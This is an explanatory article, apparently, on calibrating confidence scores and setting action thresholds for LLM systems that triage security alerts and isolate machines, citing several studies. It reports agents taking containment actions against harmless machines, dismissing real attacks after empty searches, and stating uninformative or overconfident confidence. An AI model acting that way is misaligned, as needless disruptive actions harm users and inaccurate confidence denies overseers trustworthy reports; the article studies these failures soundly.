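# Calibration and decision thresholds for AI systems that recommend cyber response actions

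## From a security alert to a response action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers, accounts and networks and respond to attacks on them. Detection software sends the SOC alerts about activity that may be malicious, and each alert needs a judgement. AI systems, many of them built on large language models (LLMs), now make some of those judgements. They search logs for further evidence, estimate whether an attack caused the alert, and recommend a response, such as closing the alert, cutting a computer off from the network or disabling an account. A decision threshold is how confident the system must be before its recommendation takes effect. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the cases it rates at 90% turn out as predicted.

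SOCs want the help because they receive so many alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. The SOC's nine members faced an average of about 135,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020, and about 25,000 a day after the SOC tightened its rules.

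### A laptop runs a suspicious command

In this invented example, at 10:14 a laptop in a company's finance department runs a command that fetches a script from an internet address no other machine there has ever contacted. A detection rule for that kind of command matches and adds an alert to the SOC's queue. The next step is triage, the decision whether to close the alert or investigate it further. The AI system looks up who had signed in, which program launched the command, and whether the IT department had planned a software rollout that morning. It finds no planned rollout, but it does find that the user opened an email attachment two minutes earlier. It outputs an 85% probability that the activity is an attack, which is called the malice probability.

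The system can now close the alert, pass it to a human analyst (escalation), or isolate the laptop from the network. An analyst would bring local knowledge to this choice, little of which appears in the alert. According to *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026), analysts deciding whether and how to act consider factors such as the assets the business most needs to protect, the kind of users it has and its compliance duties.

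Isolation is one of several response actions, steps that change the state of a system or account in response to a suspected attack. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, a manual page for the company's Defender software, also covers running an antivirus scan and restricting a machine to programs that carry a Microsoft signature. Actions that limit an attack's spread, such as isolation and blocking a domain, are called containment. An isolated laptop keeps its link to the Defender service, so monitoring continues, and an administrator can release it at any time. Isolating one laptop often does little harm, but according to the same page, devices behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation, and isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them.

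An AI system may recommend isolating a machine and wait for approval, or it may isolate the machine itself. The difference is clearest in response times. In August 2026 Microsoft described an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, that closely resembled the invented one. At 09:23:20 two detection engines fired on a suspicious command that a legitimate Windows program had launched. The software selected isolation at 09:25:02, and by 09:25:28 the machine was off the network, 128 seconds after the first detection and with no analyst involved. Microsoft chose the case to advertise its product, so it shows the mechanism at its best. At the NCSA, by contrast, an attacker broke into a server in November 2021 through a database account that had no password. The first alert went out at 03:44, but an analyst didn't notice and block the server until 07:11. Yang and colleagues report that the attacker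 used the server in the meantime to guess passwords over 5,164 connections.

Security teams often don't let tools act automatically, even though that would be faster. When attackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool flagged the malware and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that most SOCs distrust their tools' alarms enough to avoid any automated decision that could disrupt the business.

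Limiting an AI system to recommendations is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a recommendation to close a case can come close to being the decision. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) gave some analysts an AI agent's verdicts on emails that users had reported. Those analysts stayed just as diligent about emails the agent had marked malicious but were less diligent about the ones it had marked harmless. They also agreed with the agent on the harmless verdicts much more often than the control group did.

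### Four errors

If the AI system closes the laptop's alert but the script was malware, the attacker carries on and quite possibly nobody looks at the alert again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this mistake happens with five common ways of organising an LLM's investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. On 1,247 alerts replayed from a simulated company network, each approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from the attack.

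If the system isolates the laptop and the script was harmless, an accountant loses network access on payroll day. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested four LLMs that were current early that year on 40 simulated incidents each. The models had tools to isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Depending on the model, they took at least one containment action against something harmless in 45% to 82.5% of incidents.

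Escalating a harmless case takes up an analyst's time. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on companies' AI agents, reports that analysts labelled 49% of the cases reaching their review queue as false positives. Many of these were complicated but harmless sessions escalated as a precaution. Whether reviewing them was a waste of time depends on which attacks the analysts would have missed if fewer cases had been escalated.

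In the fourth error, the system correctly concludes that the laptop is under attack but picks the wrong remedy. Disabling the user's account stops an intruder who is using stolen credentials, but Microsoft notes that it does not stop malicious code already running on the machine. In Barnes's simulations, every model that acted had correctly identified the real threat, and wrong actions occurred alongside right ones. Scoring only the verdict on the alert would not detect this error.

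### Benign triggers

Many harmless alerts come from rules that work as intended. For example, a rule that looks for large volumes of data leaving a database at night will match the nightly backup. Analysts call an alert a benign trigger when the rule correctly matches legitimate activity. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts attribute most so-called false positives to benign triggers and reserve the term "false alarm" for alerts with no real security event behind them. In Microsoft's products, the equivalent reason for closing an incident is "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected".

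*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) includes such look-alikes in its synthetic test data and labels each by cause. The causes include engineers using emergency access during an outage, launches of new services, backups, and newly installed programs that no one has seen before. Security staff also regularly produce look-alikes. In the *ADR* deployment, a further 17% of reviewed cases were correct detections of non-malicious activity, mostly by the company's own offensive-security teams and penetration testers.

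At the NCSA, Yang and colleagues found that benign triggers made up 49% of alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. Failed attacks accounted for 27% and successful attacks for 0.01%, and the researchers could not establish a cause for the rest. By then, the SOC had installed a router that automatically blocked suspicious addresses. It was meant to be conservative, but about 39% of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers (calculated from the paper's counts). The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that an SOC member had set up to test the blocking.

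The probability of malice that an AI system attaches to an alert depends on which of these categories count as attacks. At the NCSA, counting failed attempts raises the share of alerts that qualify by a factor of more than 3,000 (calculated), so the probability means little without a fixed definition.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four quantities describe how a detector or triage system performs. Recall is the share of malicious cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, and it is a property of the environment, so improving the detector doesn't change it.

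People routinely underestimate what a low base rate does to precision. Take an invented detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and give it a million events of which one in 1,000 is malicious. It flags 990 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless events. Of 10,980 flags, 990 are right, so precision is about 9%. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is

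precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raising recall to 100% barely increases the share of flags that are correct. The detector would have to cut its false-positive rate tenfold, to about 0.1%, for even half of its flags to be correct.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which covers detecting attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools, reports that its model produced far more false positives than expected and attributes the excess to the base rate. It recommends accepting the false positives and having analysts sift the results, because a stricter model would miss attacks. That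 advice assumes analysts stay attentive, but the Oxford interviews with SOC staff suggest that frequent false alarms wear down their attention.

The base rate also limits how well a benchmark score predicts precision in practice. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system called AIDA, in which one LLM agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third judges between them. On their 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack (a base rate of 18%), AIDA reached 96.9% recall and 94.8% precision. If it kept the same recall and false-positive rate (1.2%, calculated) in a queue where one alert in 1,000 was an attack, its precision would fall to about 8%. Those rates could change, since another company's harmless alerts might be easier or harder to recognise. In a second test scenario, with a base rate of 5.9% and only 20 attack alerts, precision was lower, at 90.5%, even though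 the false-positive rate had roughly halved (calculated).

### Calibration and discrimination

A system's probabilities are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies. Of the alerts given an 80% probability of being an attack, about 80% should turn out to be attacks, and the same should hold for every other probability. In symbols, P(attack | stated probability = *p*) = *p*. The table shows invented results for a system that is poorly calibrated.

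| Stated malice probability | Alerts | Attacks among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 52 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 57 | 19% |
| 50% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 95% | 80 | 56 | 70% |

At the low end the numbers hold up. At the high end the system is overconfident. If the company isolates every machine rated at 95%, it should expect to cut off 4 harmless ones among the 80, and it actually cuts off 24. An average over the whole table would hide much of this, because most alerts sit in the first row, far from any isolation decision. (Scores that summarise calibration error differ in how they handle the problem.)

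The same system is good at discrimination, the ability to rank malicious cases above benign ones. Its observed frequencies rise from each row to the next, so alerts with higher numbers are more likely to be malicious. A standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless alert.

Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. Halving every probability in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, but the first two rows are no longer calibrated, because alerts now rated 2.5% and 10% are still attacks 5% and 19% of the time. Giving every alert the base rate as its probability produces perfectly calibrated numbers that are useless for telling one alert from another. A SOC that only needs to decide which alerts to read first can rely on discrimination alone. Once it attaches an action to a particular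 value, such as "isolate above 90%", it also needs alerts rated 90% to be attacks about 90% of the time.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Security papers use the word for at least three different things, and a system can have one of them without the others.

The table illustrates calibration in the statistical sense, which means that probabilities match frequencies. People also call a threshold well calibrated when it suits the harm done by errors on either side of it, so that isolating a domain controller, a server on which everyone's sign-in depends, requires more certainty than isolating a finance laptop. Even perfect probabilities are not enough to set such a threshold, because they don't measure the harm an outage would do. A threshold that performs well also doesn't prove that the probabilities are sound. For example, Microsoft says its software isolates a device only on a verdict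 held to 99% precision. The figure is the company's own, and the announcement gives no data for it. Even if the figure is right, it describes only the cases that cross the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities below the threshold are accurate.

Barnes uses "calibrated" in a third sense, to describe an agent that holds back until it has enough evidence. His study classes GPT-5.2 as "uncalibrated" because it took containment action in all 40 incidents, on average at about the fourth of 15 steps. It classes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "partially calibrated" because it acted in 62.5% of incidents and waited until about the eleventh step. None of his measures compares a stated probability with a frequency. The "partially calibrated" label may also make Sonnet look better than it is. Sonnet contained something harmless in 45% of all incidents, which is 72% of the incidents in which it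 acted (calculated), compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement in the rate across all incidents came from acting less often, and the scoring did not penalize inaction that let the attack proceed.

From here on, "calibration" on its own means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A "cost-matched" threshold is one that suits the costs, and "restraint" means that an agent waits for evidence.

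### What the probability is about

Even a calibrated number can mislead readers who mistake what it refers to. Many systems report verdict confidence, the probability that their own verdict is correct, where a reader expects malice probability. The two are equal when the verdict is "attack", but they sum to 100% when the verdict is "harmless", so 90% confidence that an alert is harmless means a 10% probability of an attack.

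A case from Tsegai and colleagues shows how confusing confidence scores can be. Seven successful mail logins to one account had arrived within three minutes. AIDA's investigating agent proposed "True Positive" with confidence 0.95. The challenging agent objected that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and rated the strength of its objection at 0.85. The judging agent then ruled "False Positive" with confidence 0.90, which was correct. The agents disagreed, but someone skimming the three numbers would think they broadly agreed. Expressed as probabilities of malice, the investigating agent's score is 0.95 and the judging agent's is 0.10. The challenging agent's 0.85 rates the strength of an argument and can't be converted into a probability of malice. AIDA avoids this confusion by having the judging agent weigh the evidence without using any of these numbers as thresholds.

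A SOC would make this mistake if it applied a single rule, "act without a human above 90% confidence", to both verdicts. The rule would let the system dismiss alerts that each have up to a 10% chance of being an attack, and with thousands of alerts a day, that could be a great many attacks. Confidence in a recommendation is even harder to convert into a probability of attack. A system may have 95% confidence that escalating the laptop's alert is right because it estimates only a 40% chance of an attack and cannot determine whether one is happening.

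The probability of malice also differs from the probability that a given action will help. Suppose a second look raises the laptop's probability of malice to 90%, and an attack, if there is one, has a 70% chance of still depending on the laptop's network connection (both numbers are invented). Isolating the laptop then has a 63% chance of interrupting an attack. In the remaining attack cases, the intruder has already stolen a password and is working from elsewhere, so the account needs to be disabled instead. Microsoft similarly says of its own product that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps.

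The answer also depends on timing. An attack was as certain at 03:44 as it was at 07:11, when the NCSA's analyst cut off the compromised server after more than three hours of scanning and password guessing. Blocking that server did not repair the weakness, and the SOC did not close outside access to the database software on certain other servers until that evening. For the invented laptop, a later investigation may establish beyond doubt that the script was malware, and therefore that there was an attack. That would not show whether isolation prevented anything, because nobody observed the same laptop left connected.

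## Where the confidence number comes from

The 85% on the laptop's alert could be a conventional classifier's score, the probability a language model assigns to the word "malicious", a percentage the model writes in its answer, the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict, or a second model's estimate of how likely the first is to be right. These numbers look alike on an analyst's screen but measure different things, so a threshold that works well with one may have no effect with another.

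### Classifier scores

A conventional classifier takes measurable features of a file or event, such as the words in a command, and turns them into a number. Training adjusts its formula until labelled attacks tend to get high numbers and harmless cases low ones. Such classifiers need little computing power and are still competitive with language models. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with eight LLMs on 178 alerts from a laboratory network, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) had the best balance between precision and recall. The SVM had an advantage because it was trained on alerts from the same laboratory, while the LLMs got no examples. An SVM's raw output, however, is a distance from the boundary between the two classes, which must be converted before it can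 be used as a probability.

Many other classifiers produce scores between 0 and 1, and these can be badly wrong on unfamiliar cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on a collection of 184,103 Windows files. MalConv separated malware almost perfectly from harmless programs built with familiar software tools. But when every harmless file built with one set of Microsoft tools was left out of the training data, it scored 18% of those files above 0.999 for malware. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools. A classifier that used structural features of the same files still ranked them almost perfectly, so the fault lay in what MalConv had learned from, and an analyst could not have detected it from the score alone.

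Some systems build a score by combining weak signals. The same study keeps a risk value *r* for each account or machine and updates it whenever a new signal of weight *w* arrives:

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. That would be a real probability if each weight were the chance that its signal reveals an attack and the signals were independent. Two rules that fire on the same command are not independent, so the formula counts one piece of evidence twice. One test raised an alert when the risk was at least 0.7, and 65 of the 114 alerts (57%) involved an attack.

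### The probability of a label token

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. If the only permitted answers are "malicious" and "benign", with logits *z*ₘ and *z*_b, then

P(malicious) = exp(*z*ₘ) / (exp(*z*ₘ) + exp(*z*_b)).

An LLM that is trained on labelled alerts and answers with a single word is in effect a text classifier, and its confidence score is the probability it assigns to that word.

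The number becomes harder to interpret when the answer is longer. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had GPT-4o extract facts from reports about hacking groups and multiplied the token probabilities within each fact. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of cases, ranged from 0.13 for the method of attack to 0.28 for the vulnerabilities exploited. Further training on examples raised the error for three of the four kinds of fact. GPT-4o was the only one of the three models tested whose provider revealed token probabilities, so a SOC that buys its model from someone else may be unable to calculate confidence this way.

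Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This often makes the verdict more accurate, but it also makes the label token's probability useless as a measure of confidence, as Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, a study from the security company CrowdStrike. By the time the model reaches the label, it has already written a sentence such as "the detection is malicious". The label token repeats that conclusion, so its probability is close to 100% whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

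The probability that the SOC wants averages over all the passages of reasoning *R* that the model might have written:

P(label | alert) = Σ P(*R* | alert) × P(label | alert, *R*), summed over every *R*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes an argument for "malicious" on 60% of attempts at the laptop's alert and for "benign" on 40%. In both cases, the label token matches the argument 99.9% of the time. The label's probability after a single attempt is then 99.9%, although the model labels the alert "malicious" on only about 60% of attempts. The label's probability misses the uncertainty over which argument the model will write because it is computed after the argument is written.

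### A percentage in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any model, even if the provider hides token probabilities. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) gave three models 100 Python tasks prone to security flaws, generated 36,000 programs, and asked each model in a separate request how likely its code was to be secure. GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by 46 percentage points on average, Qwen3-Coder-Next's by 41 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 25, almost always because the model was overconfident. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 38.3% of all programs failed the security standard even though the model had stated at least 80% confidence in them.

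Part of that gap comes from how the study posed the question. The researchers told the model to assume that the code worked, but they counted a program that failed its functional tests as insecure even if it had no exploitable flaw. Calibration improved when they left out these broken programs. All three models did even worse on 125 tasks that involved repairing real vulnerabilities in existing projects, with an average error of about 70 points each.

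*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy on general questions, but overconfidence grows as one set of tasks gets harder. The models also tend to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, though models that reason before answering do so less. Raising a SOC's threshold from 91% to 94% may therefore change very little.

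In alert triage, training can make a model's stated confidence uninformative. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* trained a small model on example answers that all gave a confidence of 0.9, and the model then gave 0.9 on every alert. The surrounding software let the model close an alert only at 0.9 or above, so this threshold never blocked a closure. In one test, the model's verdict determined whether 25 detected attacks stayed in the analysts' queue, and one version of the model removed 15 of them. The paper recommends computing confidence outside the model's text but did not test this.

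LLMs can state accurate probabilities in more favourable conditions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), they estimated how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. They were given the other agents' results on the same benchmark and were not judging their own answers. A triage model rarely has a list of comparable alerts with known outcomes, which may explain some of the difference.

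### Agreement among repeated answers

A SOC can also run the same alert several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measure how often the verdicts agree. If seven of eight runs end in "malicious", the agreement is 87.5%. The model might make a different argument in each run, so the agreement estimates the average in the formula above and avoids the problem with the label token. This method takes several times as much compute, and the result is coarse. A model that reaches the same verdict in 90% of runs will still give that verdict in all eight runs 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

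The larger weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Partway through training their system, Khanna and colleagues sampled eight answers for each of 2,048 detections, and for 5.4% of the detections all eight were wrong. More runs would not have revealed those errors. Majority voting was also one of the five approaches that dismissed so many attack alerts in the experiments by Tsegai and colleagues. Voting across separate investigations offers little protection if they all make the same unproductive search.

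Agreement between repeated runs is even weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when the randomness is switched off. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* repeated a triage run with the randomness off and got identical verdicts on all 169 alerts. In the same set of experiments, the models closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which they were shown evidence of an attack.

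Siddiq and colleagues report almost no calibration error for "sampling-based consistency", but this result needs careful interpretation. They calculate the score as the share of 20 programs that pass the security tests, so it already includes the test results it is meant to predict. A SOC has no such test to run on a live alert. It can only measure how often the model's repeated outputs agree, whether on a verdict or on a whole response plan.

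### Repairing the numbers

If a score is consistently too high or too low, past cases with known outcomes can be used to correct it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) recommends correcting scores before setting a threshold, because a threshold on raw scores may not match the actual risk. All three standard methods learn a function that converts the old score into a corrected one. They learn it from a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model.

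Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for SVMs, fits an S-shaped curve to the score *s*:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*))).

Fitting finds the *a* and *b* that make the known outcomes most likely. If the original number is a probability *p*, *s* can be its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T*:

*p*′ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

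A *T* above 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, and with two labels this is Platt scaling with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*. (LLMs have another setting called temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice. The arithmetic is the same, but the purpose is different.)

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the function *g* that minimises Σ(*y*ᵢ − *g*(*s*ᵢ))², where *s*ᵢ is an alert's score and *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, requiring only that *g* never falls as the score rises. It merges neighbouring groups of alerts when the higher-scoring group has the lower attack rate. For example, if 60 of 100 alerts in one group are attacks but only 40 of 80 are in the next group up, both groups get 100/180, or 56%.

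The table shows the three methods applied to the invented, overconfident system from the earlier calibration example, with the curves fitted to all 1,600 of its alerts.

| Stated | Observed | Temperature scaling (*T* = 1.17) | Platt scaling (*a* = 0.67, *b* = −0.76) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 19% | 23% | 16% | 19% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% | 32% | 35% |
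| 80% | 55% | 77% | 54% | 55% |
| 95% | 70% | 93% | 77% | 70% |

Temperature scaling barely helps. It can't change a confidence of 50%, and the best single *T* is close to 1 because most of the alerts are at the low end, where the original numbers were fine. Platt scaling does much better but still leaves the top group 7 points too high, which matters if the SOC isolates that group automatically. Isotonic regression matches every row exactly, but only because it was fitted to these same alerts. With few cases per group, it would fit random variation just as closely, so a fair test requires new alerts.

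Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't make the system better at telling attacks from harmless alerts. With a positive *a* or *T*, Platt and temperature scaling keep alerts in the same order. Discrimination depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. Each old threshold also has a new equivalent. If an old score of 95% becomes 77%, a threshold of 77% now selects the same alerts that 95% did before, with the same precision and recall. Isotonic regression may give two alerts with different scores the same new score, but it never reverses their order.

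Recalibration can correct a SOC's "95%" to 70%, but it cannot find a group of alerts that is 95% attacks unless the original scores already ranked such a group at the top. When a model states 0.9 every time, the best recalibration can do is replace 0.9 with the model's overall accuracy. Improving the ranking requires new information. Siddiq and colleagues added some by combining the model's stated confidence with counts of 16 risky patterns in the code, such as calls to a function that runs arbitrary text as a program.

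### CrowdStrike's second model

Another way to add information is to train a second model to estimate the probability that the first model's verdict is correct, given the alert, the verdict and the first model's reasoning. Khanna and colleagues published the most detailed test of this in alert triage in July 2026. They used Windows detections that human analysts had labelled malicious or benign. They trained on 388,336 detections from eight weeks, validated on 59,162 from the next two weeks, and tested on 42,686 from the week after that. Splitting by time is stricter than mixing the weeks, because the system is tested on activity that appeared after its training.

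Each detection is a record of what ran on a machine, which programs launched it, how common the file is and how the sensor responded. Some records also include a note from CrowdStrike's threat hunters, and the researchers instruct the model in their initial prompt to prioritise that note. Some of the system's success may therefore come from human experts who had already looked at related activity.

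The classifier is a version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers first searched automatically for a better prompt. When the search optimized only for accuracy, it raised validation accuracy from 62.0% to 87.5%, but with rigid rules such as treating every file above a certain prevalence as benign. The researchers considered these rules brittle and unhelpful to analysts, so they settled for a prompt that weighs the evidence and scored 72.0%. Next they trained the model on its own correct reasoning and on explanations generated for cases it had got wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts in the right format, then raised accuracy to 87.7% on a validation sample, almost the same as with the rejected rules. The finished classifier was right 82.6% of the time on the test week.

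The second model, which the study calls a calibrator, is another copy of Nemotron-3-Nano. To train it, the researchers ran the classifier four times on each training detection and marked every verdict correct or incorrect. The calibrator learned to answer with one of those two words. It writes no reasoning of its own, so its token probabilities remain usable. If *ℓ*_c and *ℓ*ᵢ are the log-probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", the probability that the classifier is right is

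*p* = exp(*ℓ*_c) / (exp(*ℓ*_c) + exp(*ℓ*ᵢ)).

The study reports *p* as the confidence when the calibrator outputs "correct" and 1 − *p* when it outputs "incorrect". A reported 0.95 can therefore mean that the classifier is probably right or probably wrong, depending on the calibrator's output.

The researchers then used these numbers to define confidence tiers. For each label, they sorted the validation cases by confidence and set each tier's cut-off at the lowest confidence that kept the share of correct verdicts above a target. SOC analysts chose the targets. They were comfortable closing detections automatically at 98% precision and prioritising malicious ones at 99%, and those figures define the high-confidence tier. The medium tier uses 95% for benign verdicts and 90% for malicious ones, and the low tier uses 90% and 80%. This procedure depends only on the order of the cases. The published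 results give only precision and recall at these cut-offs, so they don't show whether the calibrator's probabilities are calibrated.

The comparison system is the same base model trained to output a label without reasoning, so that the label's probability can serve as its confidence. The table shows the high-confidence tier in the test week, including versions of the system with some of the classifier's training left out, each with its own trained calibrator.

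| System | Benign recall | Benign precision | Malicious recall | Malicious precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no reasoning | 21.8% | 98.3% | 34.7% | 98.3% |
| Improved prompt only | 39.2% | 88.7% | 42.4% | 99.2% |
| Prompt and self-training | 52.2% | 90.8% | 44.1% | 99.7% |
| Prompt and reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 92.1% | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| Full system | 64.8% | 90.8% | 53.0% | 98.9% |

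The result for malicious detections is convincing because, at nearly equal precision, the full system confidently identified 53.0% of them, compared with 34.7% for the label-only model. The gain on benign detections looks larger but is harder to interpret, because the full system's precision had fallen from 98.0% on the validation data and was well below the label-only model's. At the next tier down, the label-only model found 75.6% of benign detections at 89.2% precision, so the reasoning and the calibrator may offer no advantage in closing benign cases at around 90% precision.

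When the calibrator was an untrained Nemotron, high-confidence benign recall was zero, whether or not the classifier had been trained. The calibrator's confidence scores clustered tightly around 0.731, so correct and incorrect verdicts received almost the same score and no threshold could select a group that was 98% correct. Training the calibrator raised recall to 39.2% even with an untrained classifier, and training the classifier as well added another 25.6 points.

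The researchers also tried larger general-purpose models on 1,000 test detections. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached 66.6% accuracy, about the same as the untrained Nemotron. It called 97.2% of benign detections benign, but only 54.1% of its benign verdicts were correct. These models were not trained on CrowdStrike's labels, so the comparison mostly shows the value of hundreds of thousands of labelled cases.

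All the authors work for CrowdStrike, which sells a triage assistant called Charlotte AI. The prompts use the same name for the model. The detections and labels are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check the labels. The test also covers only one week and one kind of sensor.

### Two peaks with little between them

The system's confidence values in the CrowdStrike study tend to be either very low or high enough to clear even the high threshold, with few in between.

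That leaves a SOC with less choice than the three tiers suggest. In an invented set of 1,000 alerts, 700 score above 0.95, 280 score below 0.05 and 20 lie between. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 changes the treatment of at most 20 alerts, so it adds few errors and saves little work. Those 20 alerts are also too few to show whether a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% probability.

The medium and low tiers for malicious verdicts had precision targets of 90% and 80%, yet both ended up with 92.5% precision and 82.2% recall in the test week. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the two peaks. Given how they set the thresholds, all the malicious verdicts the calibrator endorsed, taken together, probably already exceeded both targets, so both tiers contain the same cases. An analyst therefore learns nothing from seeing "medium" rather than "low" on such a verdict.

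### Missing evidence and remaining doubt

A low or middling number can also result from evidence that nobody has checked. CrowdStrike's classifier judges a single record, which may have missing fields, and it can't search for more information. Suppose it rates an alert at 60% because the record doesn't show what a downloaded script contains. Reading the script might move the probability to 95% or to 5%. Another alert might still be at 60% after an analyst has read the script, checked every log and phoned the user. Only the first alert is worth investigating further.

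If the 60% is calibrated, the possible confidence levels after reading the script must average to 60%, with a 61% chance of ending at 95% and a 39% chance of ending at 5%. Nobody can know in advance whether the script will raise or lower the confidence, but the wide spread between the two results shows that it is worth reading. A single confidence number doesn't show this spread, so a system has to report separately which checks it has made and which it has not.

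Empty searches are where the two situations are easiest to confuse. Finding nothing changes the odds of an attack by the ratio

P(nothing found | attack) / P(nothing found | harmless).

In the laptop example, the probability of an attack was 85%. Suppose a search of the laptop's network records would find something in 80% of attacks and never in harmless cases (these numbers are also invented). An empty result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability to 53%. But if the records for that hour never reached the SOC's database, the search would come back empty whether or not there was an attack. The ratio is then 1, and the probability should stay at 85%.

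LLM investigators often treat an empty result as reassuring without checking why it is empty. In experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. AIDA, the researchers' own system, lets its judging agent request another round of investigation and name the missing evidence. Training a model to reason may not be enough to fix this problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a study of general questions in which such training made models 24% worse at declining to answer when they should, averaged across two pairs of models. Some models invented the missing context.

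Some doubt remains after every available check. An intruder with an administrator's password can run the same commands as the administrator, from the same machine and at the same hour. If the logs look identical in both cases, searching more of them doesn't change the probability of an intrusion, and the SOC has to choose a response when that probability is, for example, 60%.

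## Setting thresholds from the costs of acting, asking and ignoring

Whether a SOC should act on a 60% probability of attack depends on what each possible mistake would cost. From those costs, the SOC can calculate an action threshold, which is the probability of attack above which a given action has the lowest expected cost.

### Two choices

Suppose the AI system can only isolate a machine or ignore the alert. Let *p* be the malice probability, C_FP the cost of isolating a harmless machine (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of ignoring an attack (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, isolating costs (1 − *p*)C_FP and ignoring costs *p*C_FN, so isolating is at least as cheap when

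(1 − *p*)C_FP ≤ *p*C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Many classification tools use that figure by default, but *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, warns that it is probably not the best choice. If ignoring an attack costs nine times as much as a needless isolation, the threshold is 10%, so the system should isolate some machines that are probably harmless. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the SOC doesn't have to express them in money.

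The rule is a case of cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form. In one of its examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is genuine. If the bank refuses, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is genuine. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4% (calculated). A SOC likewise needs different thresholds for different machines and actions.

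### Adding the option to ask

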